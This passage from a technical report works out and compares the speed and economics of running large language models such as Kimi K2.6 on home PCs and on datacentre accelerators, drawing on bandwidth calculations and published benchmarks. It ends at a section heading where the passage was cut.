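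The method helps only while the hardware has spare arithmetic capacity. If it cuts the reading time for the output to a third, the crossover in the 8,000-token example falls from 870 users to about 220, or fewer if we count the work wasted on wrong guesses. An operator can then use a rack fully with far fewer customers, but the limit set by arithmetic does not change.

### The same model on a home PC

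A home PC has far less bandwidth to begin with. Intel specifies two memory channels and at most 192 GB of memory for a top home processor of late 2024, the Core Ultra 9 285K. Each channel carries 8 bytes at a time. With DDR5-6000 memory, which makes 6,000 million transfers per second, the PC can read

2 channels × 8 bytes × 6,000 million = 96 GB per second.

The 285K officially supports slightly faster memory, DDR5-6400, which raises total bandwidth to 102 GB per second (HMC Tech, *Intel Core Ultra 9 285K Specs*).

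Kimi K2.6 does not fit in 192 GB. The speeds that follow for a PC with enough memory are calculations from specifications, and no one could measure them on this machine. At 4 bits, the 32 billion active weights take up 16 GB, and the PC has to read all of it for each token:

96 GB per second ÷ 16 GB = 6 tokens per second.

That is a little slower than Epoch AI's rate for human thought, which works out at about 8 tokens per second. It is fast enough for a person reading the output, but an agent that needs several million tokens for a day's software work would take more than a week to generate them.

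The processor's cache is much faster than its main memory but too small to help here. The 285K has 36 MB of shared cache, about 0.2% of the 16 GB of weights, so the processor has to read nearly every weight from main memory again for each token. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) puts the bandwidth that desktop and server processors can sustain at only 40–50 GB per second, which would halve the speed to about 3 tokens per second. That range is probably too low for a current PC, because the test machine was an old server with DDR3 memory.

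The 16 GB figure is also optimistic. Kimi K2.6 uses the same 4-bit method as the earlier K2 Thinking, and Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* says the method covers only the mixture-of-experts components. The dimensions on the model card imply that about 21 billion of the active weights belong to the experts that the model selects for each token, and about 11 billion to everything else. If the 11 billion stay at 16 bits, the PC has to read about 32 GB per token, and the ceiling drops to 3 tokens per second. The complete model is larger than 500 GB for the same reason. Artificial Analysis (2025) lists K2 Thinking at about 594 GB, which is too large even for a Mac Studio with 512 GB unless the owner compresses it further. On the rack, reading the larger file once would take 1.03 milliseconds instead of 0.87.

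Long texts slow the PC moderately further. The KV cache reaches about 4.5 GB at 128,000 tokens, by Epoch AI's figures. Reading it along with the 16 GB of weights would reduce the speed from 6 tokens per second to fewer than 5.

### Reading the input on a home PC

The PC falls much further behind in prefill, where arithmetic limits the speed. Current home processors perform roughly 1 trillion FLOP/s. Eight cores at 5 gigahertz, each doing 32 operations on 32-bit numbers per cycle, would peak at 1.3 trillion. More cores and instructions for 8-bit numbers can raise this several-fold, so 1 trillion is a low, round estimate.

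Suppose someone gives Kimi K2.6 a 128,000-token input, about the length of a long novel. Counting only the weights, the work is

2 × 32 billion × 128,000 = 8.2 × 10¹⁵ operations.

A PC running at 1 trillion FLOP/s would take 2 hours and 17 minutes to do this. A single GB200 accelerator, at its peak of 10 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, would take 0.8 seconds. These times exclude attention, which at this length adds about twice that much work on top. With attention included, the PC would take nearly seven hours and the accelerator about four seconds. The accelerator runs attention at 8 bits, which is half as fast as 4-bit.

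Much of this 10,000-fold difference comes from the accelerator's speed at low precision. According to Nvidia's specifications, one GB200 accelerator runs at about 80 trillion FLOP/s at 32 bits, only 80 times the PC's 1 trillion. At low precision it is thousands of times faster than the PC, because it has special units that multiply whole blocks of low-precision numbers at once. Language models work well enough at low precision to use these units, and most home processors have nothing comparable.

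AMX, a block-multiplication unit that Intel introduced in its server chips, raises one processor's peak 16-bit speed from about 18 trillion to 144 trillion FLOP/s, according to *CoX-MoE* (2026). *DualPace* (2026) found in tests that a 12-core server processor could be nearly 100 times slower than an RTX 4090 gaming card on the main matrix operations without AMX, but only about 10 times slower with it. However, *Automated Tensor Scheduling for Hybrid CPU-GPU LLM Inference on Consumer Devices* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that AMX is largely limited to server processors.

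A PC that keeps the KV cache does not have to read the same document again for a follow-up question. An assistant that answers many questions about one long text therefore spends the two hours reading it only once. An agent that keeps opening new files and web pages needs time to read each of them.

### A model that fits

Many people who run AI at home choose a smaller model. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Liu and colleagues used in their tests on a laptop, has about 30 billion weights, of which about 3 billion are active. At 4 bits it takes up 15 GB, so it fits in a PC with 32 GB of memory. The PC reads 1.5 GB per token:

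96 GB per second ÷ 1.5 GB = 64 tokens per second.

That is well above 35 tokens per second, which Epoch AI treats as the minimum speed users will accept. The PC can therefore run this small model at a comfortable speed for one person, although speed doesn't measure what the model can do. A GB200 accelerator could in theory generate more than 5,000 tokens per second with the same model.

Prefill would still be slow. At 1 trillion FLOP/s, the PC would need 48 seconds to read 8,000 tokens and 13 minutes to read 128,000, again counting only the weights. Someone who pastes in a long report would wait much longer for the first word than for the rest of the answer.

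A gaming GPU removes most of this delay if the whole model fits in its memory. An RTX 5090 has room for all 15 GB, and its bandwidth of about 1,800 GB per second allows at most 1,200 tokens per second. The card is much less useful for larger models. Liu and colleagues note that PCIe 4.0, the usual connection between a card and the rest of the PC, carries at most 32 GB per second. Sending the weights across it for every token would be slower than letting the CPU read them from system memory at 96 GB per second.

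Home users therefore often split a model between the GPU and the CPU. If an RTX 5090 holds half of the weights used for each token, it finishes its half almost at once and then sits idle until the CPU finishes the rest, so the model runs only 1.9 times as fast as on the CPU alone. Liu and colleagues reached up to 3.3 times the decode speed of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models at home, by choosing more carefully which pieces of each layer to keep on the GPU.

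### How large the gap is

The gap depends on the stage of inference and on how many people share the accelerator. The figures in this table come from the calculations above, all for Kimi K2.6 at 4 bits. They assume the model fits in memory, although neither a PC nor a single accelerator has enough to hold it. The accelerator's output with batching is 1/72 of the rack's output with 870 users.

| Task | Home PC (CPU) | One GB200 accelerator | Ratio |
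|---|---|---|---|
| Writing for one user | 6 tokens per second | 500 tokens per second | About 80 |
| Writing with batching | 6 tokens per second (one user) | About 9,300 tokens per second | About 1,500 |
| Reading 128,000 tokens, weights only | 2 hours 17 minutes | 0.8 seconds | About 10,000 |

For one user, the speed ratio equals the ratio of the bandwidths, 8,000 to 96 GB per second. It is the same for any model that both machines could hold.

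Batching multiplies the speed gap by about another 18. The PC reads 16 GB of weights for each token it writes. With a batch of 870 users, the rack reads 500 GB of weights to write 870 tokens, or 0.57 GB per token, plus about 0.3 GB of KV cache for each user, which comes to less than 0.9 GB per token. Adding users would reduce the weights read per token but not the cache, since each user's cache is different.

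Most requests involve both reading and writing. For the request in Epoch AI's example, with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, the PC would spend about eight and a half minutes on the input and nearly three on the output. The rack completes about 670 such requests per second. On these figures, one rack matches roughly 450,000 PCs, or 200,000 if each PC manages 4 trillion FLOP/s instead of 1 trillion. Both numbers assume that the rack has enough customers to fill its batches and runs at its theoretical peak. Using Epoch AI's adjusted throughput of 400,000 tokens per second would lower them by 40%, without accounting for the PCs' own losses.

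Adding accelerators helps a single user much less than these totals might suggest. Several chips can each read part of the weights, but they have to exchange results many times for every token, which takes time. Erdil calculated that Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, could write at most 234 tokens per second for one user, on 26 H100s. The bandwidth of one H100 would allow 24 tokens per second if the model fitted on it, so 26 chips give about ten times the speed of one. More chips would make the model slower. A rack's main advantage is the number of people it can serve at once.

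### Why batching favours large operators

A home PC could hardly use batching even if it had the users. By Erdil's formula its critical batch size is

0.5 bytes × 1 trillion ÷ (2 × 96 billion) = 2.6 users,

compared with about 310 for the GB200. The PC has so little arithmetic to spare that it could not write more than 16 tokens per second with Kimi K2.6 for any number of users. Speculative decoding gains less on such a machine for the same reason, since checking several guesses at once needs the same spare arithmetic.

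Small groups gain little from sharing a mixture-of-experts model in any case. If the model chooses experts evenly and independently, Erdil's formula for the share it has to read is

share of experts read = 1 − (1 − 1/s)ᵇ

where b is the number of users and s is the total number of experts divided by the number active for each token. Kimi K2.6 selects 8 of its 384 experts, so s is 48.

| Users in the batch | Share of experts read | Compared with one user |
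|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1 |
| 8 | 16% | 7.5 times as much |
| 100 | 88% | 42 times as much |
| 870 | Nearly 100% | 48 times as much |

A machine shared by eight people would have to read almost eight times as much expert data as it would for one person, and would save mainly on the weights that every token uses. On the home PC, total output would rise from 6 to about 9 tokens per second, or little more than one token per second each. The large savings start at around 100 users, when the batch already uses most of the experts and another user adds few new ones. Real models choose experts a little less evenly than this assumes, which would help small groups somewhat.

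An operator serving hundreds of users at once needs much less hardware time per token than an individual does. With Kimi K2.6, a single user would occupy a GB200 accelerator for 2 milliseconds per token, whereas a token in a full batch on the rack takes about 0.1 milliseconds of one accelerator's time. Someone who bought accelerators for private use would pay for the whole machine and leave most of its capacity idle.

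An operator needs far more than 870 customers to keep 870 places filled, because most people use a model for only part of the day. If each customer's model writes for half an hour a day, and this use is spread evenly around the clock, the operator needs about 42,000 customers to fill a single rack. In practice people use AI mostly in the daytime, so the operator would need customers in several time zones or work that can wait until night. Agents are easier to schedule, and a company with several hundred of them running continuously could fill a rack by itself.

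The rack's internal network adds to the advantage. SemiAnalysis explains that a GB200 rack can spread the experts across dozens of chips without using the slower links between racks. Each chip then holds only a few experts from each layer and receives every token in the batch that is routed to those experts.

These economies matter less to someone whose PC would otherwise sit idle. Liu and colleagues name privacy, offline use and predictable response times as reasons to run models locally, and some users will accept a slower model to get them. But a chip in a busy datacentre supports much more work than the same chip in a home, which matters when chips are scarce.

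### What narrows the gap

Models with fewer active weights make home machines more useful, although the speed ratio between home machines and accelerators stays the same. A PC that reads memory at 96 GB per second can reach 35 tokens per second if the model has no more than about 5.5 billion active weights at 4 bits. A person who already gets text at a comfortable speed gains little from an accelerator that writes 80 times as fast. But the most capable open models have been getting bigger. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active. At 4 bits the model would need 1.4 TB of memory, and a PC with that much memory would write fewer than 2 tokens per second.

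Lower precision has a similar effect. Going from 4 bits to 2 would double the PC's maximum decode speed and halve the memory the model needs, but an accelerator's decode would speed up too. Prefill speeds up only if the processor can do arithmetic faster at the lower precision. Many home processors can't do 2-bit or 4-bit arithmetic, so they have to convert the weights to a larger format first. Lower precision can also make the model worse. Moonshot AI reports that compression often substantially degrades models that write long chains of reasoning, and it trained K2 Thinking with the 4-bit format in mind to avoid this.

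Faster home memory reduces the ratio. Ordinary memory is improving slowly. Intel's *Performance Index* includes tests of a $199 processor from 2026 with DDR5-7200 memory, which delivers 115 GB per second, 20% more than DDR5-6000. Machines with shared memory are much faster. A DGX Spark, at about 270 GB per second, is 30 times slower than a GB200 accelerator instead of 80 times, and a Mac Studio, at 820 GB per second, is 10 times slower.

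More memory channels have the same effect, and so does combining a server processor with consumer GPUs. *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design* (2026) describes a machine with two low-end server processors and one or two consumer GPUs that ran a 4-bit version of DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese reasoning model, at 28 tokens per second. That speed is usable for one person, but few homes have such a machine.

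Home processors need better arithmetic units for faster prefill, and some are getting them. Apple's M5 chip has units for multiplying matrices, and *BaseRT* (2026), a program for running models on the chip, uses them to speed up prefill. These units do little for decode, which is still limited by memory bandwidth.

Even home machines with faster memory and better arithmetic usually serve one person at a time. A Mac Studio with enough memory for Kimi K2.6 could write about 51 tokens per second for its owner, a tenth of what one GB200 accelerator could write for a single user. That accelerator's share of a full rack's output would be about 180 times the Mac Studio's speed.

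## Benchmarks of accelerators and home machines

Accelerators and home machines fall short of their calculated ceilings by different amounts.

SemiAnalysis runs a public benchmark of accelerators called InferenceX, which covers chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and OpenAI. According to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, the testers load an open model onto the chips and send it requests of a fixed length, such as 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. They repeat the test with different numbers of simultaneous users, and record the speed each user gets and the total speed per chip. Each result links to a public log with the exact software and settings, so anyone with the same hardware can repeat the test.

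### Fast answers or a large total

An operator who gives a few users fast answers gets less total output from the same hardware. In one example from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut throughput per chip from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200.

Nvidia's newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, shows the same trade-off in MLPerf Endpoints, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. With 1,536 requests at once, it generated 48,929 tokens per second, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). Each user received 32 tokens per second, and one in ten waited more than nine seconds for the first token. With five requests at once, each user received 161 tokens per second, but the total fell to 804.

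Accelerators serving a single user run far below the speed their memory bandwidth would allow. Generating each token with GLM-5, an open Chinese model with 744 billion weights, requires reading about 42 GB of weights at 8 bits. Eight B200 accelerators can together read 64 TB per second, which would allow about 1,500 tokens per second. With conventional software, the fastest 8-bit result for 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens was 114 tokens per second, on the newer B300.

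SemiAnalysis attributes the low speeds more to delays between steps than to bandwidth. Conventional software runs the model as thousands of small programs, one after another, and each takes time to start, finish and pass on its results. A newer program called TileRT combines them into one that runs continuously. On eight B200s it reached 340 tokens per second, still only 22% of the ceiling, and 494 (32%) when the input was just 1,000 tokens long. TileRT also supports very few models and serves one request at a time on each server, so it suits customers who will pay extra for speed.

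### Epoch AI's correction

Epoch AI estimated these losses by fitting its formula to 111 InferenceX runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture as Kimi K2.6. On average, the uncorrected formula predicted speeds five times too high. Epoch AI added three corrections, and the values that best fit the measurements were 65% of rated arithmetic, 30% of rated bandwidth and a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The bandwidth figure is low partly because it also reflects the time chips spend exchanging data.

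The delay alone would limit one user to 200 tokens per second, no matter how many chips shared the work, unless speculative decoding produced several tokens per step. TileRT's results suggest that better software can shorten the delay.

A rack with enough users loses much less speed. Epoch AI's estimate for a GB200 rack falls by only a little over a third, to 400,000 tokens per second, because arithmetic sets the limit at that scale. But reaching that speed takes far more than the 870 users of the idealised calculation. With 870 users and no speculative decoding, the corrections increase the reading time from 1.3 to 4.3 milliseconds and add 5 milliseconds of delay, so the rack would write only about 90,000 tokens per second. At 35 tokens per second per user, the minimum Epoch AI allows, 400,000 tokens per second is enough for about 11,000 users.

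The 400,000 figure is also an extrapolation, because the largest InferenceX runs of these models used far fewer chips than a full rack. Epoch AI's totals for the world's chips already include the corrections.

### AgentX

Fixed-length requests resemble a single question to a chatbot, but a coding agent repeatedly sends its growing history to the model, pauses while its tools run, and sometimes starts other agents to handle parts of the task. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a test of this kind of work that SemiAnalysis added to InferenceX in August 2026.

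AgentX replays recorded sessions of coding agents. The text is artificial, but each session keeps its original lengths, pauses and pattern of sub-agents. The median input is 140,000 tokens, and in the median case up to 99.2% of the input could come from the KV cache of earlier turns. Each session starts with a unique marker, so it can reuse its own cache but not another session's. A valid run lasts at least 15 minutes. SemiAnalysis spent more than $3 million on the dataset and runs the full set of tests on more than 1,000 chips that together draw about 2 megawatts.

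SemiAnalysis tested GLM 5.3, a later model with 744 billion weights. At 8 bits and 64 tokens per second for each user, Nvidia's H200 produced 844 tokens per second per chip at a cost of $0.40 per million tokens, and AMD's MI325X produced 688 at $0.44. AMD's newer MI355X, running the model at 4 bits and 82 tokens per second for each user, produced 17,397 tokens per second per chip, at a cost SemiAnalysis puts at $0.02 per million.

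These AgentX totals almost certainly include input tokens. The MI325X system was running only about one session, and at 64 tokens per second that session could hardly have generated 688 tokens per second for every chip. Most of the tokens counted were probably input read from the cache, which takes little computation, so the totals are not comparable with output speeds from the fixed-length tests.

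Artificial Analysis has a similar benchmark, AA-AgentPerf, which counts how many agents a system can run at once while keeping to a set speed. Forkast reports that a GB300 rack supported 91,507 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens per second, or about 11 watts per agent. A server with eight AMD MI355X chips supported 3,551. Artificial Analysis set up the AMD system without AMD's engineers, so better tuning might raise that number.

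### Why FLOP/s alone misranks chips

A chip's rated arithmetic speed is a poor guide to how many tokens it can generate. The table shows results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion weights, run at 4 bits with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The token speeds come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview*, and the last row gives each chip's rated 4-bit arithmetic speed.

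| | B200 | B300 | MI355X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per second per chip, at 75 for each user | 255 | 247 | 91 |
| Output tokens per second per chip, at 100 for each user | 117 | 193 | 57 |
| Rated speed (trillion operations per second) | 9,000 | 13,500 | 10,066 |

The MI355X has a higher rating than the B200, the same bandwidth and more memory, yet it generated about a third as much at 75 tokens per second. The B300's extra arithmetic capacity brought no gain over the B200 at that speed, but at 100 tokens per second the B300 generated much more. Each chip ran the software that gave its best result, so these differences reflect the state of the software as well as the hardware.

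Epoch AI published its Inference Performance Index in November 2026 to compare chips on the same work. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) describes how the index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Nexithon Technologies reports that the index rates a GB300 at roughly 25 H100s for agent work, although the GB300 performs only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second. Counting chips by FLOP/s would therefore understate what a GB300 can do by a factor of about ten. The index also rates a GB300 in a rack of 72 at 1.9 times a B300 in a server of eight, although both use the same generation of silicon. All the chips in the rack can exchange data over fast links.

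Memory capacity helps explain how a GB300 chip with 2.5 times the arithmetic of an H100 can do 25 times the work. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory. Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 GB, which leaves room for the KV caches of about 31 users with 128,000 tokens each, or four per chip. A GB300 rack has 20 TB and could hold the caches of about 4,300 such users, or 60 per chip. The H100s run out of memory long before they have a batch large enough to keep their arithmetic units busy. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) describes the same problem more generally, noting that chips running an agent can run out of memory while most of their arithmetic capacity and bandwidth is unused.

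WEKA, which sells storage, and Nebius, a cloud company, tested this on a server with eight B300s. They ran 512 coding sessions of DeepSeek V4 Pro for eight hours. When the server could keep old KV caches on flash storage, it wrote 3.7 times as many tokens as with HBM alone. Without the flash storage, 60% of its prefill work went on text it had processed earlier in the session. WEKA had an interest in this result, but the size of the gain fits the memory arithmetic.

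The index is calculated from assumptions about the model and the workload, so the factor of 25 applies to long agent sessions and would be smaller for short questions that need little cache. Other tests also show a large gain for agents. Nvidia reports that in AA-AgentPerf a GB300 rack ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200, which has more memory than the H100.

### Tuned software and chosen workloads

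Results for the same chip can change within weeks as engineers improve the software. In September 2026, SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) reported that Google's TPUv7 delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than the B200 and B300. That test used Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion weights, at 8 bits with single requests. By November, the TPU produced 1.2 to 2.7 times as many tokens per dollar as the B200, B300 and MI355X in AgentX results with GLM-5.2 at 8 bits.

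Nvidia's chips still beat the TPU on that model when they ran it at 4 bits, with some loss of quality. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports that after the TPU also did well against the GB300 on Qwen3.5, Nvidia had engineers and AI agents work nights and weekends to improve its own result. Few customers could put that much effort into a single model. But InferenceX mostly uses publicly available software settings, and developers targeting AgentX have made more than 70 improvements to common serving programs. Ordinary operators can use most of these too.

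Measured performance depends on the workload as much as on the tuning. In August, Nvidia reported from its own measurements that Vera Rubin had up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300 on recorded coding sessions (Koparkar, 2026, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*). In November, it claimed a gain of "more than 10x" from MLPerf Endpoints (Koparkar, 2026, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*). Both can be true, but a forecast of AI workers would differ threefold depending on which figure it used. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight kinds of accelerator and found that the best one changed with batch size, text length and model size.

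All these tests also use open models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the size or design of their leading models, so the benchmarks are only a rough guide to how many copies of those models a chip can run.

### Home processors

Measurements of home machines are more scattered. In mid-2026, Artificial Analysis' *Testing inference at all system scales* still listed benchmarks of workstations and portable devices as coming later. Most figures come from software developers and reviewers, who each use their own models and settings.

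The documentation of llama.cpp includes a test of LLaMA 7B, an older Meta model, at 4 bits on an unnamed processor with very short texts. The processor wrote 4 tokens per second with one thread, or stream of instructions, and about 17 with eight threads, but was no faster with 32. The model takes up 3.8 GB, so the processor was reading about 63 GB per second from memory, roughly two-thirds of the theoretical maximum for a current home PC. Reading the input sped up from 32 tokens per second with eight threads to 59 with 32. This fits the calculation that memory bandwidth limits how fast a home PC writes, while arithmetic limits how fast it reads the input.

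Storing a model's weights at very low precision makes it faster, though by less than the saving in memory suggests. Microsoft's bitnet.cpp runs models whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1, which take about 1.6 bits each. In the *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (2025), Microsoft researchers tested such a model, with 2 billion weights, on a laptop with an Intel Core i7-13800H. It wrote about 34 tokens per second, compared with 15 for the 16-bit Qwen2.5 1.5B. It was 2.2 times as fast, and its weights took up less than a sixth of the memory.

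Microsoft also says that bitnet.cpp can run a model with 100 billion such weights on a single CPU at 5 to 7 tokens per second. Those weights would take up about 20 GB, so a PC that reads 96 GB per second would need faster memory to reach even 5 tokens per second. The model was a dummy that the developers made to test speed, so the test did not measure the quality of its output.

### Server processors with a gaming card

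Server processors read from many more memory modules than home processors, and some have AMX units. KTransformers, an open program from China, keeps most of a large model in the server's memory and uses one gaming GPU for the parts that every token needs. Its developers ran DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, at about 4 bits on two 32-core Intel Xeon processors with an RTX 4090D. The machine wrote about 11 tokens per second, compared with 4.5 for llama.cpp on the same processors. It read input at 255 tokens per second with AMX and 74 without.

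Together, the two processors can read about 614 GB per second, enough for at most 28 tokens per second. KTransformers reached 40% of that. The machine had hundreds of gigabytes of server memory, so its speed is a poor guide to what an ordinary PC can do.

### Gaming GPUs and shared memory

A gaming GPU can run a small model for one person almost as fast as an accelerator. Xiongjie Dai's *GPU Benchmarks on LLM Inference* (2024) compares cards running Llama 3 8B at 4 bits in llama.cpp. The RTX 4090 generated 128 tokens per second and an H100 with a PCIe connection generated 144, although the H100 has twice the memory bandwidth. llama.cpp is mainly for home use, and the H100 would do better with datacentre software and many users.

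Machines with shared memory generate tokens more slowly. In its *NVIDIA DGX Spark In-Depth Review* (2025), the research group LMSYS ran gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, at 4 bits. The DGX Spark generated 50 tokens per second, compared with 205 on the RTX 5090. With Llama 3.1 8B at 8 bits, the Spark generated 20.5 tokens per second for one user, 60% of its ceiling, and 368 in total for 32 users. A home machine with good arithmetic units can therefore generate many more tokens per second by batching requests, if it has enough users.

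In results collected by llama.cpp's users, Apple's Mac Studio with the M3 Ultra generated 92 tokens per second with LLaMA 7B at 4 bits, or 43% of its ceiling at that precision. At 16 bits it generated 40 tokens per second, or 65% of its ceiling. The percentage is lower at 4 bits because the machine reads less data for each token, so fixed delays take up a larger share of the time. This effect is much larger in accelerators.

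### The measured gap

The table lists these speeds. The ceiling is the bandwidth limit for one user. Cost and power figures for the two home machines are based on launch prices and rated power. The RTX 5090's figures exclude the rest of the PC.

| Machine | Model, precision and text length | Users | Tokens per second | Share of ceiling | Per dollar and per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU with llama.cpp | LLaMA 7B, 4-bit, 64 in, 16 out | 1 | 16 | About 65% | |
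| Laptop CPU with bitnet.cpp | BitNet 2B, 1.6-bit | 1 | 34 | | |
| Two server CPUs and RTX 4090D | DeepSeek-R1, 4-bit | 1 | 11 | 40% | |
| Mac Studio (M3 Ultra) | LLaMA 7B, 4-bit, 512 in, 128 out | 1 | 92 | 43% | |
| DGX Spark | Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit | 1 | 20.5 | 60% | |
| DGX Spark | Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit | 32 | 368 | | |
| DGX Spark | gpt-oss-20b, 4-bit | 1 | 50 | | 12 per $1,000; 0.2 per watt |
| RTX 5090 | gpt-oss-20b, 4-bit | 1 | 205 | | 103 per $1,000; 0.36 per watt |
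| RTX 4090 | Llama 3 8B, 4-bit, 1,024 out | 1 | 128 | 62% | |
| H100 (PCIe) | Llama 3 8B, 4-bit, 1,024 out | 1 | 144 | 35% | |
| Eight B200s with TileRT | GLM-5, 8-bit, 8,000 in, 1,000 out | 1 | 340 | 22% | |
| One B200 in a larger system | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 4-bit, 8,000 in, 1,000 out | Many, at 75 each | 255 | | |
| One H200 in a larger system | GLM 5.3, 8-bit, AgentX | About 12 sessions, at 64 each | 844, probably including input | | $0.40 per million tokens; 0.62 per watt |

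The models differ too much to compare tokens per second directly, but multiplying each speed by the gigabytes of weights read per token gives a common measure. The CPU in the llama.cpp test read 63 GB per second. The eight B200s with TileRT read the equivalent of 14.3 TB per second, or 1.8 TB per chip. By this measure, an accelerator serving one user is about 28 times as fast as a home CPU, well below the calculated 80. If the B300s that generated 114 tokens per second also worked in a group of eight, the ratio with conventional software would be nearer 10.

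The calculated gap of about 1,500 is better supported when an accelerator serves many users at once. Epoch AI's corrected estimate for Kimi K2.6 is equivalent to 5,600 tokens per second for each accelerator in the rack. A PC with enough memory that reached two-thirds of its ceiling would generate 4 tokens per second, so the ratio is about 1,400. An operator who promises faster answers loses much of this advantage. If throughput fell thirtyfold, as it did in the InferenceX example between 25 and 260 tokens per second for each user, the ratio would drop to around 50.

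The gap in prefill is also close to the calculated one. Reading 59 tokens per second with LLaMA 7B takes about 0.8 trillion operations per second, near the 1 trillion assumed for a home PC. At 65% of its rated 4-bit speed, a GB200 would be about 8,000 times as fast, compared with the calculated 10,000.

Datacentres also use less power per token. A GB200 rack draws about 120 kilowatts, so Epoch AI's 400,000 tokens per second come to about 3.3 tokens per second per watt. That is nine times the RTX 5090's figure, even though the rack's model uses about nine times as many weights per token. Rated power is only a rough guide to actual use, however. Golden and colleagues found that Nvidia's datacentre GPUs drew 45–60% of their rated power during decode, and a gaming card generating text for one person may also draw less than its maximum.

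## How many home machines could run capable models

Home machines can take work from datacentres only if the models that fit on them are good enough to do it. Memory is the main factor in how good those models are and how many machines can hold them.

### How far home models trail the best

In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on a single top gaming GPU, such as the RTX 5090, matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. It compared them on four measures: GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions; MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge; the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests; and LMArena, where people vote between two models' answers. For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, which the Korean company LG released in July 2025, answered 74% of the GPQA questions correctly. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024, and GPT-5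 scored 85% in August 2025.

Epoch AI warned that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks. A model tuned this way can match an older, larger one on science questions and still do worse at work that no benchmark covers.

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, tracks the best open models that Apple's most expensive MacBook Pro could run. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the laptop's memory stayed at 128 GB and its memory bandwidth rose only from 400 to 614 GB per second. For five dates in that period, the author chose the best open model that fitted in memory and wrote at least 5 tokens per second. The score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10, for Llama 3 70B, to 47, for DeepSeek V4 Flash, doubling every 10.7 months on average.

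Nearly all of this gain came from the models. The largest jump, from 14 to 33, came with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion weights for each token. The laptop could therefore run it faster than the older, smaller 70-billion-weight models, which had to read about 40 GB per token. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion weights and fits only because a programmer compressed most of them to about 2 bits each, which cut the file to 81 GB.

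The doubling time is a limited measure of progress, because a score of 40 does not mean that a model is twice as capable as one that scores 20, and the growth rate depends heavily on the low starting score. Another year of doubling at this pace would take the score to 102, above the index's maximum of 100. The article projects 75, which does not follow from its own growth rate. The scores also come from uncompressed models running in datacentres. The author expects a 4-bit copy on a laptop to score 1 to 3 points lower, and the 2-bit version of DeepSeek V4 Flash to lose slightly more. The laptop also generates text 30–50% more slowly once the text passes about 10,000 tokens.

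Two smaller models in the same article matter more to most owners because these models can run without a 128 GB laptop. Qwen3.6 27B scores 46 and takes up 15 GB at 4 bits, while Qwen3.6 35B-A3B scores 43 and takes up 19 GB. Either would fit in a PC with 32 GB of memory. On a PC that reads 96 GB per second, the 27B model could write at most 6 tokens per second, because it uses all its weights for every token. The 35B-A3B model could write up to 60, because it uses only about 3 billion weights, or 1.6 GB, per token. An ordinary PC with enough memory can therefore run, at a comfortable speed, a model that scores only four points below the best one for the 128 GB laptop.

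### Which questions a home model can answer

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often home models give an acceptable answer, using about a million questions and more than 20 open models with at most 20 billion active parameters. About half the questions came from real ChatGPT conversations, and most of the rest were reasoning problems. The best home model of 2023 answered 23% of the questions acceptably, the best of 2024 answered 49%, and the best of 2025, gpt-oss-120b, answered 71%. That model takes up 63 GB. Qwen3-8B, which fits easily in a PC with 16 GB of memory, answered 57.5%.

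For the ChatGPT questions, an answer counted as a success if an AI judge rated it at least as good as the answer from Qwen3-235B. Qwen3-235B is an open model and was not the best available, so a success does not mean the home model matched the leading closed models.

The 71% for a single model is a better guide to what a home user would get than the study's headline figure of 88.7%, which counts a question as answered if any of the 20-odd models got it right. A user doesn't know in advance which model will succeed, and with so many attempts, some will succeed by luck, particularly on multiple-choice questions.

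The questions were all single requests, whereas much paid work takes many steps. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also ran two small tests of agents, with 245 tasks in all, on a Mac Studio with 128 GB and on a server with eight H100s. On GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that require tools, the open model MiniMax-M2.5 completed 14% on the Mac and 16% on the server. On tasks in a computer terminal, it completed 37.5% on the Mac and 39.7% on the server. Compressing the model to fit the Mac therefore reduced its accuracy only slightly, but the Mac took about 11 times as long over each task. The model failed more than four in five GAIA tasks on both machines, and adding more machines would not have helped with those.

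### A lag behind a moving frontier

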